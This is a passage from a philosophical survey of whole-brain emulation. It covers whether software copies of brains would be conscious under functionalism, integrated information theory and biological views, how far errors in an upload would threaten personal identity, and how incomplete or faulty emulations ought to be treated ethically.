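Searle objected that a simulation copies the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and simulated lactation produces no milk. He thought an artificial nervous system, or a Martian brain with a different chemistry, might also have this power, and he considered whether they do an empirical question.

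As with Block's nation of human neurons, people's intuitions about the water pipes are weak evidence, because a man turning one valve a second would need more than three million years to use every synapse once.

Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really does add, and that digital money is real money. A simulation loses whatever depends on a particular material and keeps whatever depends only on the pattern. Searle's comparison of a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm can't show which kind of thing a mind is, so in using it he assumes what he needed to prove.

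A running program, unlike one printed on paper, also has physical effects. In a working computer, the charge in one memory cell helps determine the charge in others. Searle accepted that a running program has the power to produce its next stage, but thought it had no others. Functionalists can reply that producing the next stage, in the right way, may be all a brain has to do to have a mind.

### When a simulation has the right causes

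Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say what "the right way" means. They agree with Searle that consciousness is absent in many cases, such as a film of a brain, a connectome stored in a file, or a table that merely lists the right answers. But they deny that it is absent in every simulation.

Their example is a tiny system with two parts, $x$ and $y$, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input $u$ and updates itself:

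$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

$\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is $x$. If both parts start at 0 and the system receives a single input of 1, followed only by 0s, the 1 goes to $y$, then to $x$, then back to $y$. The output therefore alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as the system runs. Several quite different machines could produce this output, but they respond differently when someone interferes with $y$.

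| Machine | How it produces the output | What happens if someone holds $y$ at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two memory cells in a loop | Overwrites the same two cells at each step | The 1 stops circulating and the output stays at 0 |
| Unfolded circuit | Uses a new pair of parts for each step, with no loops | No single part is $y$, so someone would have to hold a different part at every step |
| Lookup table | Finds the stored output for the inputs so far | Nothing in the table corresponds to $y$ |
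| Recording | Replays one sequence | Nothing corresponds to $y$, and the output is wrong if the inputs change |

Kanai and Ma count only the first machine as having the same internal organisation as the original. A copy of a brain would have to behave correctly and also respond as the brain would if someone disturbed its internal parts. Those parts must be stable physical states that affect what the computer does next, not just labels assigned by an observer. If consciousness depends on this organisation, any machine organised this way is conscious, even if people call it a simulation.

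They acknowledge that this conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. They leave open the difficult questions of whether consciousness depends on such organisation and whether ordinary computers can have it.

They also give a version for imperfect copies. If the copy's organisation differs from the brain's by less than $\varepsilon$, its experience differs by less than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how sensitive experience is to organisation. This is reassuring only if $L$ is fairly small, and nobody has measured $L$ or knows how to.

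Their standard would probably rule out some programming shortcuts that do not affect behaviour. Feng's human-scale simulation, for example, regenerates its synapses from a formula. Between spikes, no memory cell holds the strength of any particular synapse, so an experimenter could not weaken one without rewriting the program. A version that stored every synapse would produce the same spikes, but its organisation would be closer to the brain's.

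### Why integrated information theory rules out software

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, implies that even the version with stored synapses would not be conscious. The theory starts from features that its supporters believe every experience has, such as existing for the person having it and being a unified whole. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) is the latest formal statement of how these features translate into physical terms.

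Roughly, a conscious system has to affect itself as a whole, meaning that its present state must constrain its own past and future states more than its parts would if they acted separately. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which is estimated by working out how much of the system's power to affect itself would disappear if it were cut where the cut would do least damage.

If two units each copy the other's state, cutting the connection in either direction changes what the pair does, so Φ is above zero. If only one unit affects the other, blocking influence in the opposite direction changes nothing, so Φ is zero. For the same reason, any network in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, however intelligently it behaves. When candidate systems overlap, IIT counts only the one with the highest Φ as conscious.

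In integrated information theory (IIT), the units have to be physical things, such as neurons or transistors, and a simulated neuron is not one of them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even while running faithful simulations of a human brain. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably divide into many parts with hardly any causal structure, whatever program it ran. But under IIT a silicon brain whose physical parts affected each other much as neurons do would be conscious, so the theory does not require living tissue.

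In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory to a small case. They took four connected units, each either on or off, and designed a basic computer from similar units that could run a program simulating the four. The computer has 117 units and does everything the original does. The original scores 391.25 ibits, the theory's unit of measurement, and the computer scores less than 6. They also showed that the mismatch does not depend on what the simulated system does, so they expect that a computer simulating a brain's neurons might not have the brain's experiences either.

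Nobody can check this directly for a brain, because there are too many ways to divide it into two groups. Four units can be divided in 7 ways and 117 units in about $8 \times 10^{34}$ ways, and a brain has far more parts than that.

If IIT is right, improving an emulation's software would not make it more conscious. A crude chip with plenty of physical feedback might have more experience than an ordinary computer running a perfect program, which would have almost none. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises this result on the grounds that a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with digital substitutes would have to lose consciousness without ever behaving differently.

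Kanai and Ma question how IIT divides a computer into parts. They agree that consciousness must depend on a system's own structure, but think that treating transistors as the units is an outside observer's choice. Units made of many transistors might better describe the computer's own organisation. They also question the rule that only the system with the highest Φ is conscious. If experience can exist at more than one level of detail, a computer could support it at the level of simulated neurons, whatever its transistors are doing. These objections are reasonable, but they show only that IIT might be wrong about software.

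### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019), the best-known criticism of IIT, starts from the mathematical fact that a network without loops can reproduce the behaviour of any network with loops, to any desired accuracy. The simplest way is to give each moment its own layer, as in the unfolded circuit above. At a millisecond per layer, one minute of a human brain's activity would need 60,000 layers, each with a counterpart for every neuron. Nobody could build this, but the argument also works for much smaller circuits.

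In one thought experiment, surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no loops. The implant responds to incoming spikes with the same output spikes as the original tissue, so the patient describes the sound of rain exactly as before. IIT implies that something about the patient's consciousness may have changed, but no experiment that relies on what the patient says or does could detect the change.

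Doerig and colleagues argue that looking inside the brain can't settle the matter, because researchers are still trying to find out which brain activity goes with consciousness. IIT's supporters can therefore either accept that a system without loops might be conscious, in which case the theory is false, or insist that it isn't, in which case nobody can test the claim.

A network's Φ can also be raised without changing its behaviour. Doerig and colleagues describe how to insert a device with a very high Φ and then cancel its effect on the output. The network's supposed level of consciousness can then be as high as the designer likes. With a suitable device, a system could report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

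Supporters of IIT accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, so they expect identical behaviour to sometimes come with different experiences. They can also test the theory on people first. Approximate measures of Φ are high in people who are awake and low in people in a coma, and there is little reason to distrust people's reports of being awake. If the theory keeps succeeding in humans, its supporters can extend it to machines whose reports are harder to interpret. This approach uses measurements of brain activity as evidence, which the unfolding argument excludes. The argument fails without that exclusion, but accepting it would create the same problem for nearly every theory of consciousness.

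Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, replied that IIT leaves consciousness with no effect on anything measurable, including what people say about it. If so, nobody could trust those reports, yet IIT is based on them. This is a serious worry, although IIT's supporters could say that feedback loops do produce the reports in human brains, even if another machine could produce the same words without them.

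The unfolding argument does not show that a software copy would be conscious. If the original would say "I am conscious", an accurate emulation will say so too, whether or not it is conscious. Functionalists are therefore no more able than supporters of IIT to test their verdict on an emulation by asking it.

### Life, metabolism and brain waves

Seth thinks the main thing a software copy loses is life. Computer designers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. In a brain, activity continually changes the cells that produce it, and there is no clear line between the activity and the cells. An algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not the time between them, so a computer can pause between two steps for a second or a year, but a living brain has to keep using energy and repairing itself or it will die.

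Seth connects this to the brain's role in keeping the body alive. The brain predicts and regulates things like heart rate and blood chemistry, and he thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being a self come from this regulation. That regulation depends on cells that constantly rebuild themselves. Seth therefore thinks consciousness might require life, down to the level of metabolism, but he does not claim to have proved it.

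Kanai and Ma reply that biological naturalists have to say what living material contributes. A program could include any regulation it provides, along with a simulated body, so they should identify anything else it contributes. Seth's side can answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, since the computer keeps running when the simulated blood sugar falls to zero. But the simulated person would still collapse, and it is unclear why the computer's condition should matter more than the person's.

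The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also emphasises metabolism, which takes place among molecules constantly jostled by heat and water. He adds the brain's large-scale electrical dynamics, in which huge numbers of cells vary their voltages together. This produces rhythms that spread across the brain, and the electric fields around the cells may affect other cells without passing through synapses. A program can calculate such a rhythm without any similar wave passing through the computer. Chandaria and colleagues group this idea with IIT as a view about physical causes. If the electrical patterns are enough, a machine that isn't alive could have them too.

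The electrical claim is probably the easiest to test. Researchers can apply weak electric fields to brain tissue and see whether the timing of neurons' firing changes. If it does, an emulation that leaves out the fields will produce errors that its builders could detect by comparing it with recordings. Researchers can also test whether disturbing signals from the heart changes people's emotions, or which changes in energy supply alter what people perceive.

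Such experiments can show that a process affects the brain, and so that an emulation should include it, but not that the process has to be physically present rather than calculated. A modeller who learned that fields affect spikes could add equations for the fields, and the software would then match the brain again. If a field changed someone's experience without affecting any spikes, the person couldn't report the change. A better emulation could therefore accommodate most of the parts of the biological view that researchers can test.

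### Could brain-like chips do better?

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta argues that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate" than like the electronic chips in Chalmers's replacement argument. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (2026), Brinz asks what would count as a duplicate and whether neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, could be one.

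Brinz illustrates the difference with a simple model of a forest fire, in which each square on a grid is empty, holds a tree, or holds a burning tree. A laptop can run the model, but nothing burns. Students could instead put candles on a chessboard and light or remove them according to the rules. The flames are real, but they spread only because the students light the next candle. If the students set out matches close enough together and light one, heat spreads the fire without their help. Brinz counts only the matches as a duplicate, because they share the forest's relevant physical properties and change through the same kind of process.

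What is relevant depends on the model. An artificial heart duplicates a real one as a pump, but not as living tissue. To see what a brain duplicate might need, Brinz takes a 2008 model of a million neurons and half a billion synapses and derives six requirements:

- parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses
- spikes
- activity based on the movement of ions
- synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes
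- synapses that change over both short and long periods
- the right connections between all of these

Engineers have met most of these requirements separately. A silicon neuron from 1991 produces spikes much like those of a cell in the cortex, though on a voltage scale about ten times larger. Other devices use gradients of ions, and one team connected an organic device directly to living cells, whose dopamine changed the strength of the connection. The SpiNNaker2 system has up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish brain. But no chip comes close to combining all these features.

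Duplicating only the brain's computations is easier. For this, Brinz requires each quantity in the model to have a matching physical quantity in the chip that varies in proportion to it. Digital computers don't meet this requirement. In a common format for storing numbers, changing 1 to 2 reduces the number of memory cells that hold a 1 from seven to one, so the total charge may fall even though the number doubles. A memristor, a component whose resistance changes with the current that has passed through it, can store a synapse's strength as a proportional resistance. Brinz thinks analogue chips with memristors could duplicate small networks in this sense, as long as the chip's neurons and synapses are wired together as the model requires.

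It is less clear why proportionality should matter for consciousness. Doubling a digital number has the same effect on the rest of the simulation as doubling a resistance. The wiring requirement seems more important. On an ordinary computer, the memory cells for two connected neurons are no more closely linked than those for two unconnected ones, which is also why IIT gives software such a low score.

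Whether brain-like hardware would remove the objection therefore depends on who is objecting:

| View | What a software copy lacks | Would a brain-like chip supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's power to produce mental states | Perhaps, but he did not say what gives brains this power |
| IIT | Physical parts that affect each other as neurons do | Yes, if its physical connections were close enough to the brain's |
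| Seth | Life and metabolism | No, unless the hardware also had to keep itself alive |
| Godfrey-Smith | Metabolism and large-scale electrical patterns | Possibly the electrical patterns, but not the metabolism |
| Chirimuuta | Most of what a real neuron does | Not with any existing chip |

A neuromorphic chip would not necessarily satisfy IIT, because some of these chips are ordinary digital processors arranged to handle spikes efficiently. The components of an analogue chip vary slightly and can drift over time, so a synapse copied from a scan might not keep the strength its builders gave it. Someone who wanted to satisfy IIT might therefore have to accept a less accurate copy of the person than software could provide.

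## At what degree of alteration does an upload stop being the same person?

Even if an upload has a mind, it could be somebody else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive. So even people who think the right organisation guarantees consciousness can't assume it also preserves identity.

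"The same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike but still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is still the same ball. When people say that a friend is "no longer the same person" after an accident, they usually mean that the friend's character has changed, not that the friend has died. Errors and edits obviously change what an upload is like, but it is harder to say whether enough of them would mean that the original person no longer exists.

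### What keeps someone in existence

On one view, a person survives as long as enough of their brain remains to be the brain of a living person. Some philosophers instead tie survival to the whole living organism. An upload made by slicing and scanning a dead brain is not the same person on either view, however accurate it is.

Other philosophers think that a person's psychology has to continue. Parfit describes direct connections between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. He calls the connectedness strong if at least half as many connections hold over a day as in nearly every actual person's life. People are strongly connected to themselves yesterday but not to themselves twenty years ago. Strong connectedness therefore can't be the criterion of identity, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Instead, the theory requires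 continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections, and the right kind of cause. On the narrow version, this is the normal cause, a continuing brain, so an upload would not be the same person. On the wide version, any reliable cause will do, including an accurate scan.

Parfit thought that identity is not what matters. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Even if we knew all the facts, there might be no answer to whether it is the same club. Parfit thought questions about people could be "empty" in the same way. In his view, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, and connectedness comes in degrees. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) accepts the unsettling consequence that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

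Finally, some people hold that every copy is a new person with memories of someone else's life. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind were an abstract object, like the text of a novel rather than a printed copy. One person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies. The leading theories of identity assume that a mind is a particular thing, so Goldwater thinks they are incompatible with uploading.

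### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers distinguishes destructive uploading, which destroys the brain to scan it, from non-destructive uploading, which leaves the original alive. Gradual uploading replaces the neurons one at a time. Chalmers uses the same process in his argument about consciousness, but here the question is whether the person survives.

His pessimistic argument starts with a non-destructive upload of Dave. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. Destructive uploading produces the same DigiDave and merely removes BioDave. If DigiDave was not Dave in the first case, it is hard to see how destroying a brain could make him Dave in the second.

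One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the biological original, is gone. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to a separate body. Chalmers prefers to compare the case to an imagined operation that puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. Dave might survive as both successors without being identical to either. This avoids the absurd result that two people with different experiences are one person, but it doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's property.

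In the optimistic argument, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. If no single month's replacement ends Dave's existence, then the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Anyone who denies this seems committed to saying that one particular month, or even a single neuron, made the difference, and would have to explain why the everyday death of neurons doesn't kill people too. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds, and finally makes it instant. If Dave survives the slow versions, it is hard to say why he wouldn't survive the instant one.

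Pessimists can answer that the intermediate stages matter. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, develops this reply using immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later ones. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become integrated. After ten units of time, the number of integrated parts depends on the speed of replacement:

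- At one part per unit of time, 97 parts are integrated.
- At five parts per unit, 85 are.
- At ten parts per unit, 70 are.

If someone replaces all 100 parts at once, none are integrated, and the old object does not help cause the new one's next state. A person might therefore survive gradual uploading but not scanning and copying.

Weber responds to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that the speed of replacement can't determine whether someone survives. They imagine a series of cases that starts with replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and gets steadily faster. No point in the series looks like the boundary between life and death. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases but points out that people already accept them for trees and cars. This is a good defence of the consistency of Weber's view, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts the wide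 psychological theory, which doesn't require the hardware to continue.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading, but the research described in earlier sections is heading towards the destructive kind.

### When the copy contains errors

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume perfect copies, and so does Parfit's Physical Spectrum, a range of cases in which scientists replace anything from none to all of someone's cells with exact duplicates. His Combined Spectrum is more useful for thinking about faulty uploads, because the new cells differ from the old ones. At the near end, Parfit loses a few memories and starts to enjoy acting. Further along, he has more and more of the actress Greta Garbo's memories, traits and features. At the far end, scientists destroy him and build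 a replica of Garbo.

The person is clearly Parfit at the near end and clearly not at the far end. Either replacing one more cell at some point in between turns him into someone else, although nobody could ever detect which cell, or the question of whether the person is Parfit has no answer in some of the middle cases. Parfit found the undetectable boundary much harder to believe. He thought only something like a soul, which is either wholly present or wholly absent, could create one, and he saw no evidence for souls.

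To apply this to emulation, suppose a destructive scan records all of someone's wiring but fails to read the strength of some synapses. The builders fill each gap with the average strength for that type of synapse across many people. If the gaps are a random share $p$ of the synapses, the correlation between the copy's strengths and the original's, within each type, is

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

This gives 0.995 when 1% of the strengths are averages, 0.84 when 30% are, and 0.32 when 90% are. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how much error a person could survive.

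The effect on memory would depend on how the brain stores it. If each memory needed 20 particular synapses to be exactly right, 82% of memories would survive when 1% of synapse strengths were replaced with averages, but fewer than one in a thousand would survive when 30% were. If each memory were instead spread over 1,000 synapses and needed only half of them, nearly all memories would survive at 30% and almost none at 90%. Most of that loss would happen in a narrow range, with about 90% of memories intact at 48% replacement but only 11% at 52%. A steady increase in error could therefore make the person collapse fairly suddenly, even if there is no soul to lose.

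Real brains probably have some redundancy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that removed whole dendritic branches from neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, without significantly changing which angles the neurons responded to most strongly. But the experiment tested vision, not memory, and the fly compass networks described earlier lost accuracy when every connection changed by just 1%.

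The table assumes the redundant kind of storage.

| Position | 1% averages | 30% averages | 90% averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Not the original, because the brain is gone | Not the original | Not the original |
| Psychological continuity, with any reliable cause | The same person | Probably the same person, if character and intentions survive as well as memories | Probably someone else |
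| Parfit | About as good as ordinary survival | Less of what matters, and perhaps no answer about identity | Very little of what matters |
| Every copy is a new person | A new person very like the original | A new person fairly like the original | A new person with a few traces of the original |

The amount of error affects survival only on the views in the two middle rows. On the other two views, even a perfect upload would be a different person. If memories were fragile, the answers in the middle rows at 30% would be much closer to those at 90%.

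This case differs from Parfit's spectrum in two ways. The scan ends all physical continuity before the first error occurs, so only the psychological connections vary. The errors make the copy more like an average person rather than a particular person such as Garbo. Even if the strength of every synapse were replaced, the copy would keep the original's pattern of connections, which might hold some memories.

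Bernard Williams's best-known example supports bodily continuity. A surgeon tells a patient that, during a painful operation, he will erase the patient's memories and give him Napoleon's memories and character. Most people would still dread the pain, as if they expected to be the one who felt it. If they are right, someone whose living brain underwent 90% averaging would also survive. Parfit replies that his Physical Spectrum supports the opposite conclusion just as strongly, since it is hard to believe that replacing cells with exact duplicates could kill anyone.

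Williams's example also raises a problem for the view that survival comes in degrees. Nobody can feel 70% of a pain by being 70% of the person who has it. Parfit agreed that it makes no sense to call a future pain "partly mine". He thought people in the middle cases should accept that they already know everything about what will happen, though he admitted this is hard to believe.

Builders might try to repair an upload's lost memories using diaries and relatives' accounts. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years later, the climber seems to remember the shout, but only because the companion described it. A repaired memory could likewise be accurate and feel real, but it would not come from the experience through the brain or the scan. Repairs might therefore make an upload more convincing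 without connecting it any more closely to the original person.

### Ageing, injury and amnesia

People also lose psychological connections in ordinary life. An upload with many errors might remember more of its original's last week than most people remember of any week twenty years ago. People survive those twenty years because each day is strongly connected to the next. An upload has to keep its connections to the original through a single copying step, so it is fairer to compare them with a person's connections to who they were the day before.

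People with amnesia usually lose memories of their own past but can still speak, swim and recall general facts. Defenders of the psychological theory can say that a person survives even complete amnesia, because character, beliefs and desires continue. By the same reasoning, an upload could lose many personal memories and remain the same person if most of the rest of its psychology were intact. Averaging might threaten identity more than amnesia does, because it would affect skills and temperament as well as memories.

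Brain injuries that transform someone's character are a closer comparison. On Parfit's narrow version of the theory, a radical change of character preserves continuity if it comes from ageing, experience or deliberate effort, but not if it comes from unwanted tampering with the brain. An injury looks more like tampering, yet families and courts still treat the patient as the same person. But patients keep the same body and most of the same brain, so these cases can't show whether psychology alone would be enough.

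### What people expect

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them. They asked whether an optimal whole-brain emulation would be a real revival that let experience continue. Of the 22 who answered:

- 13 (59%) mostly or fully expected that it would
- 3 (14%) leaned towards yes
- 1 (5%) was unsure
- 1 (5%) leaned towards no
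- 4 (18%) mostly or fully expected that it would not

This sample is small and unrepresentative. The team invited 46 people, mainly conference speakers and their contacts, and many people in the field have careers or money at stake. The question assumed an optimal emulation, so the answers don't show how much error the respondents would accept.

Philosophers are more divided. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. In the 2020 survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35.2% thought the person would survive and 40.1% thought the person would die.

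Asking the upload whether it is the same person would not help. One biostasis practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too, while a sceptic's emulation would probably be distressed to learn what it was. Parfit similarly argued that somewhere along his Combined Spectrum the resulting person would stop believing that he was Parfit, but that this would not show where Parfit stops existing.

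### Speed, pauses and copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy of emulations, or "ems", some running at a thousand times human speed and others at a thousandth. Running faster does not in itself change an em's identity, because its mind goes through the same states in the same order. It would affect the em's relationships, since a ten-minute phone call from a friend at human speed would seem to last about a week. It could also affect identity indirectly, because the em would live through a thousand years of experience in a calendar year, and few connections to the original person might last that long.

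A pause resembles dreamless sleep, as long as the program resumes from the state in which it stopped. But if survival depends on keeping the same hardware, every move to a different server might be as bad as the original scan. On the wide psychological theory, such a move makes no difference.

Two copies of a person begin with the same memories but soon have different experiences, so they can't both be identical to the original. Parfit imagines that he committed a crime before a machine made a replica of him, called Backup. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed. Most people would side with Backup, although he has all the memories and traits that connect Parfit to the crime. Parfit thinks this shows that most people believe identity is more than those connections. He suggests that if it isn't, perhaps nobody ever deserves punishment.

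In Hanson's scenario, most ems are temporary copies that do a short task, often about an hour long, and then end. He expects ems to regard this as choosing not to remember part of their lives. That fits a psychological view fairly well if another copy continues from just before the task, because only about an hour of memories is lost. But McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose ending would be a death. Others think deleting a branch can be acceptable if its memories persist. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually or changes in jumps as copies grow apart.

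### Editing a mind

Hanson's ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain. Switching off tiredness for an afternoon would be much like drinking coffee, and would change only the upload's circumstances. Permanently removing the capacity for pain could change more than circumstances, because pain shapes people's fears, caution and sympathy for others. Changing someone's loyalties, ambitions or temper would alter their psychological connections directly.

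Hanson doubts that engineers could make very large changes. He assumes that people will learn to copy brains long before they understand them, and that nobody can usefully reorganise something so complex beyond a limited set of tweaks. Sandberg and Bostrom partly support the first assumption. They think builders need an accurate list of a brain's parts and local rules, but little understanding of the whole. Hanson expects perhaps a thousand useful tweaks. These might reduce an interest in art, sex or parenting, or expand or shrink particular brain regions, but would probably not remove major human abilities.

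The opposing argument is that copying would make brains much easier to understand. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation as ideal for experiments and as a possible form of human enhancement. Researchers could start a thousand copies from the same state, make a different change to each, and compare the results. At a thousand times human speed, a year of experience would take under nine hours. Researchers could find useful edits by trial and error, much as breeders improved animals before anyone understood genes.

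Trial and error has limits, because edits can interact and some harm might take decades of experience to appear. A thousand edits form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Even so, Hanson's limit looks too strict for a world with cheap, fast copies. He also assumed that AI built from scratch would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived. AI is already well beyond that in many kinds of work, while nobody has convincingly emulated even a worm. Future engineers may therefore have far better tools for understanding brains than he expected.

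Chalmers thinks that if large edits become possible, a person could survive even a complete change in how their mind is organised, as long as it happened one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity throughout. But if each edit preserved 90% of the remaining psychological connections to the original, only 35% would remain after ten edits, and fewer than 10% after 22. The psychological theory would still count every version as the same person, because each would be strongly connected to the one before. On Parfit's view, the person who agreed to the first edit would have much less reason to care about the last version, whether or not it was still the same person.

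## How should incomplete or faulty emulations be treated?

Builders will have to decide what to do with faulty emulations long before anyone can edit an upload's personality. The first emulations of mammals will probably have missing regions, badly traced wiring and wrong parameter values. Isbister's model of healthy rat cortex already produced epilepsy-like bursts at some settings. A more complete model that went wrong might be delirious or in pain but unable to report it, because the same fault had damaged its speech. Its builders could easily mistake its condition for an ordinary bug.

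Doctors have made a similar mistake with people. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she woke and slept but did not respond, and her doctors presumed she was unconscious. After recovering, she wrote that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of having her airway suctioned. Birch told the podcast 80,000 Hours that specialists who review diagnoses of such patients estimate that about 40% are wrong. If builders deleted an emulation as a failure, it could not later correct them as Bainbridge could correct her doctors.

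### Sandberg's principle

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. He wrote that animal emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). By this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so it is "better safe than sorry".

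Sandberg gave Ars Technica two examples of evidence against a model being conscious. If its electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the copy would probably not be close enough to worry about. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model was not conscious, but this worried him more because the model would be closer to a real brain.

His main practical proposal is virtual pain relief. Modellers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which should work better than any drug. But they would first have to know which signals those are, and the usual anatomy may be a poor guide in a faulty model. Removing pain would still leave fear, nausea and boredom. Some experiments also need the unpleasant states. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* gives the example of testing a drug on an emulated hamster to find out whether it causes pain or nausea,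 which requires a hamster that can feel both.

Human trials raise harder problems. Scanning will probably destroy the brain, so Sandberg compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, and he thinks their makers would have a duty to care for them. If it would be wrong to let a person with the same injuries die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He acknowledges that this could leave researchers caring for many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and do nothing to improve the technology.

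An emulation that dies and restarts from yesterday's backup loses a day of memories, which Sandberg considers a partial death, less bad than an ordinary one. He leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment knowing that a backup will replace it. The restored backup would not remember the pain, but the copy in the experiment would still have suffered.

### A fly, a piece of cortex and a damaged person

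Shiu's point-neuron fly model is the easiest case. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, meaning that it would be irresponsible to ignore the realistic possibility that they have good or bad experiences. But treating the model like a living fly would require very little, because even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on invertebrate research.

The model also seems to meet Sandberg's exception, because its activity is so unlike a fly's. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and in the version that Minnick's team ran, odours activated far too many cells. The Doom program's use of dopamine neurons to register damage is the most uncomfortable detail in the September demonstrations, since neurons of that group signal punishment in living flies. In Shiu's model, though, dopamine neurons only excite their targets. If a later model gave dopamine its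 real effects on learning and internal state, the comparison with punishment would be harder to dismiss.

An isolated model of cortex has no clear "corresponding animal system", because no rat consists only of cortex. The closest living counterparts are the disconnected hemispheres described earlier, whose slow waves resemble those of deep sleep, and brain organoids. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, thinks it reasonable to doubt that current organoids are sentient, because they have no working brainstem and scientists agree that a brain-dead person feels nothing. He would count an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles.

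The random input that keeps today's cortex models active does not do this, so by Birch's rule they are not candidates. But a modeller studying sleep would have good scientific reasons to add an artificial arousal system, and might not realise that this changed the model's moral position. Seizures are also less reassuring than Sandberg suggests, because although seizures across the whole brain usually cause unconsciousness, many people remain aware during seizures confined to one area.

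Sandberg's principle is most convincing for a damaged human emulation, whose counterpart is a person with a brain injury. Birch's proposals for unresponsive patients also apply well to such an emulation. He wants doctors to treat apparent signs of pain as pain, to consider the patient's interests in every important decision, and to delay decisions about ending life support until the patient's condition has stabilised.

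Unlike doctors, builders could also pause the patient. A paused emulation feels nothing and needs storage but no processing, so pausing would remove much of the expense that worries Sandberg. But a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from death, and he is unsure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one.

Researchers could also adapt a test that Adrian Owen's group used on unresponsive patients. The group asked patients to imagine playing tennis to answer yes to a question, and finding their way around a house to answer no. Brain scans of some patients showed clear answers. The test might be easier on an emulation, because researchers could read the activity of every simulated neuron. But it would work only if the emulation could still understand speech.

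### Objections to assuming so much

Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, treats Sandberg's conclusions as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a premise by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If the ability to suffer earns protection, software could have enforceable rights, and Cook thinks this should make people question the case for animal rights. The argument works only on readers who already find the conclusion absurd, and many people would not find it absurd to help an emulated person who was begging for pain relief.

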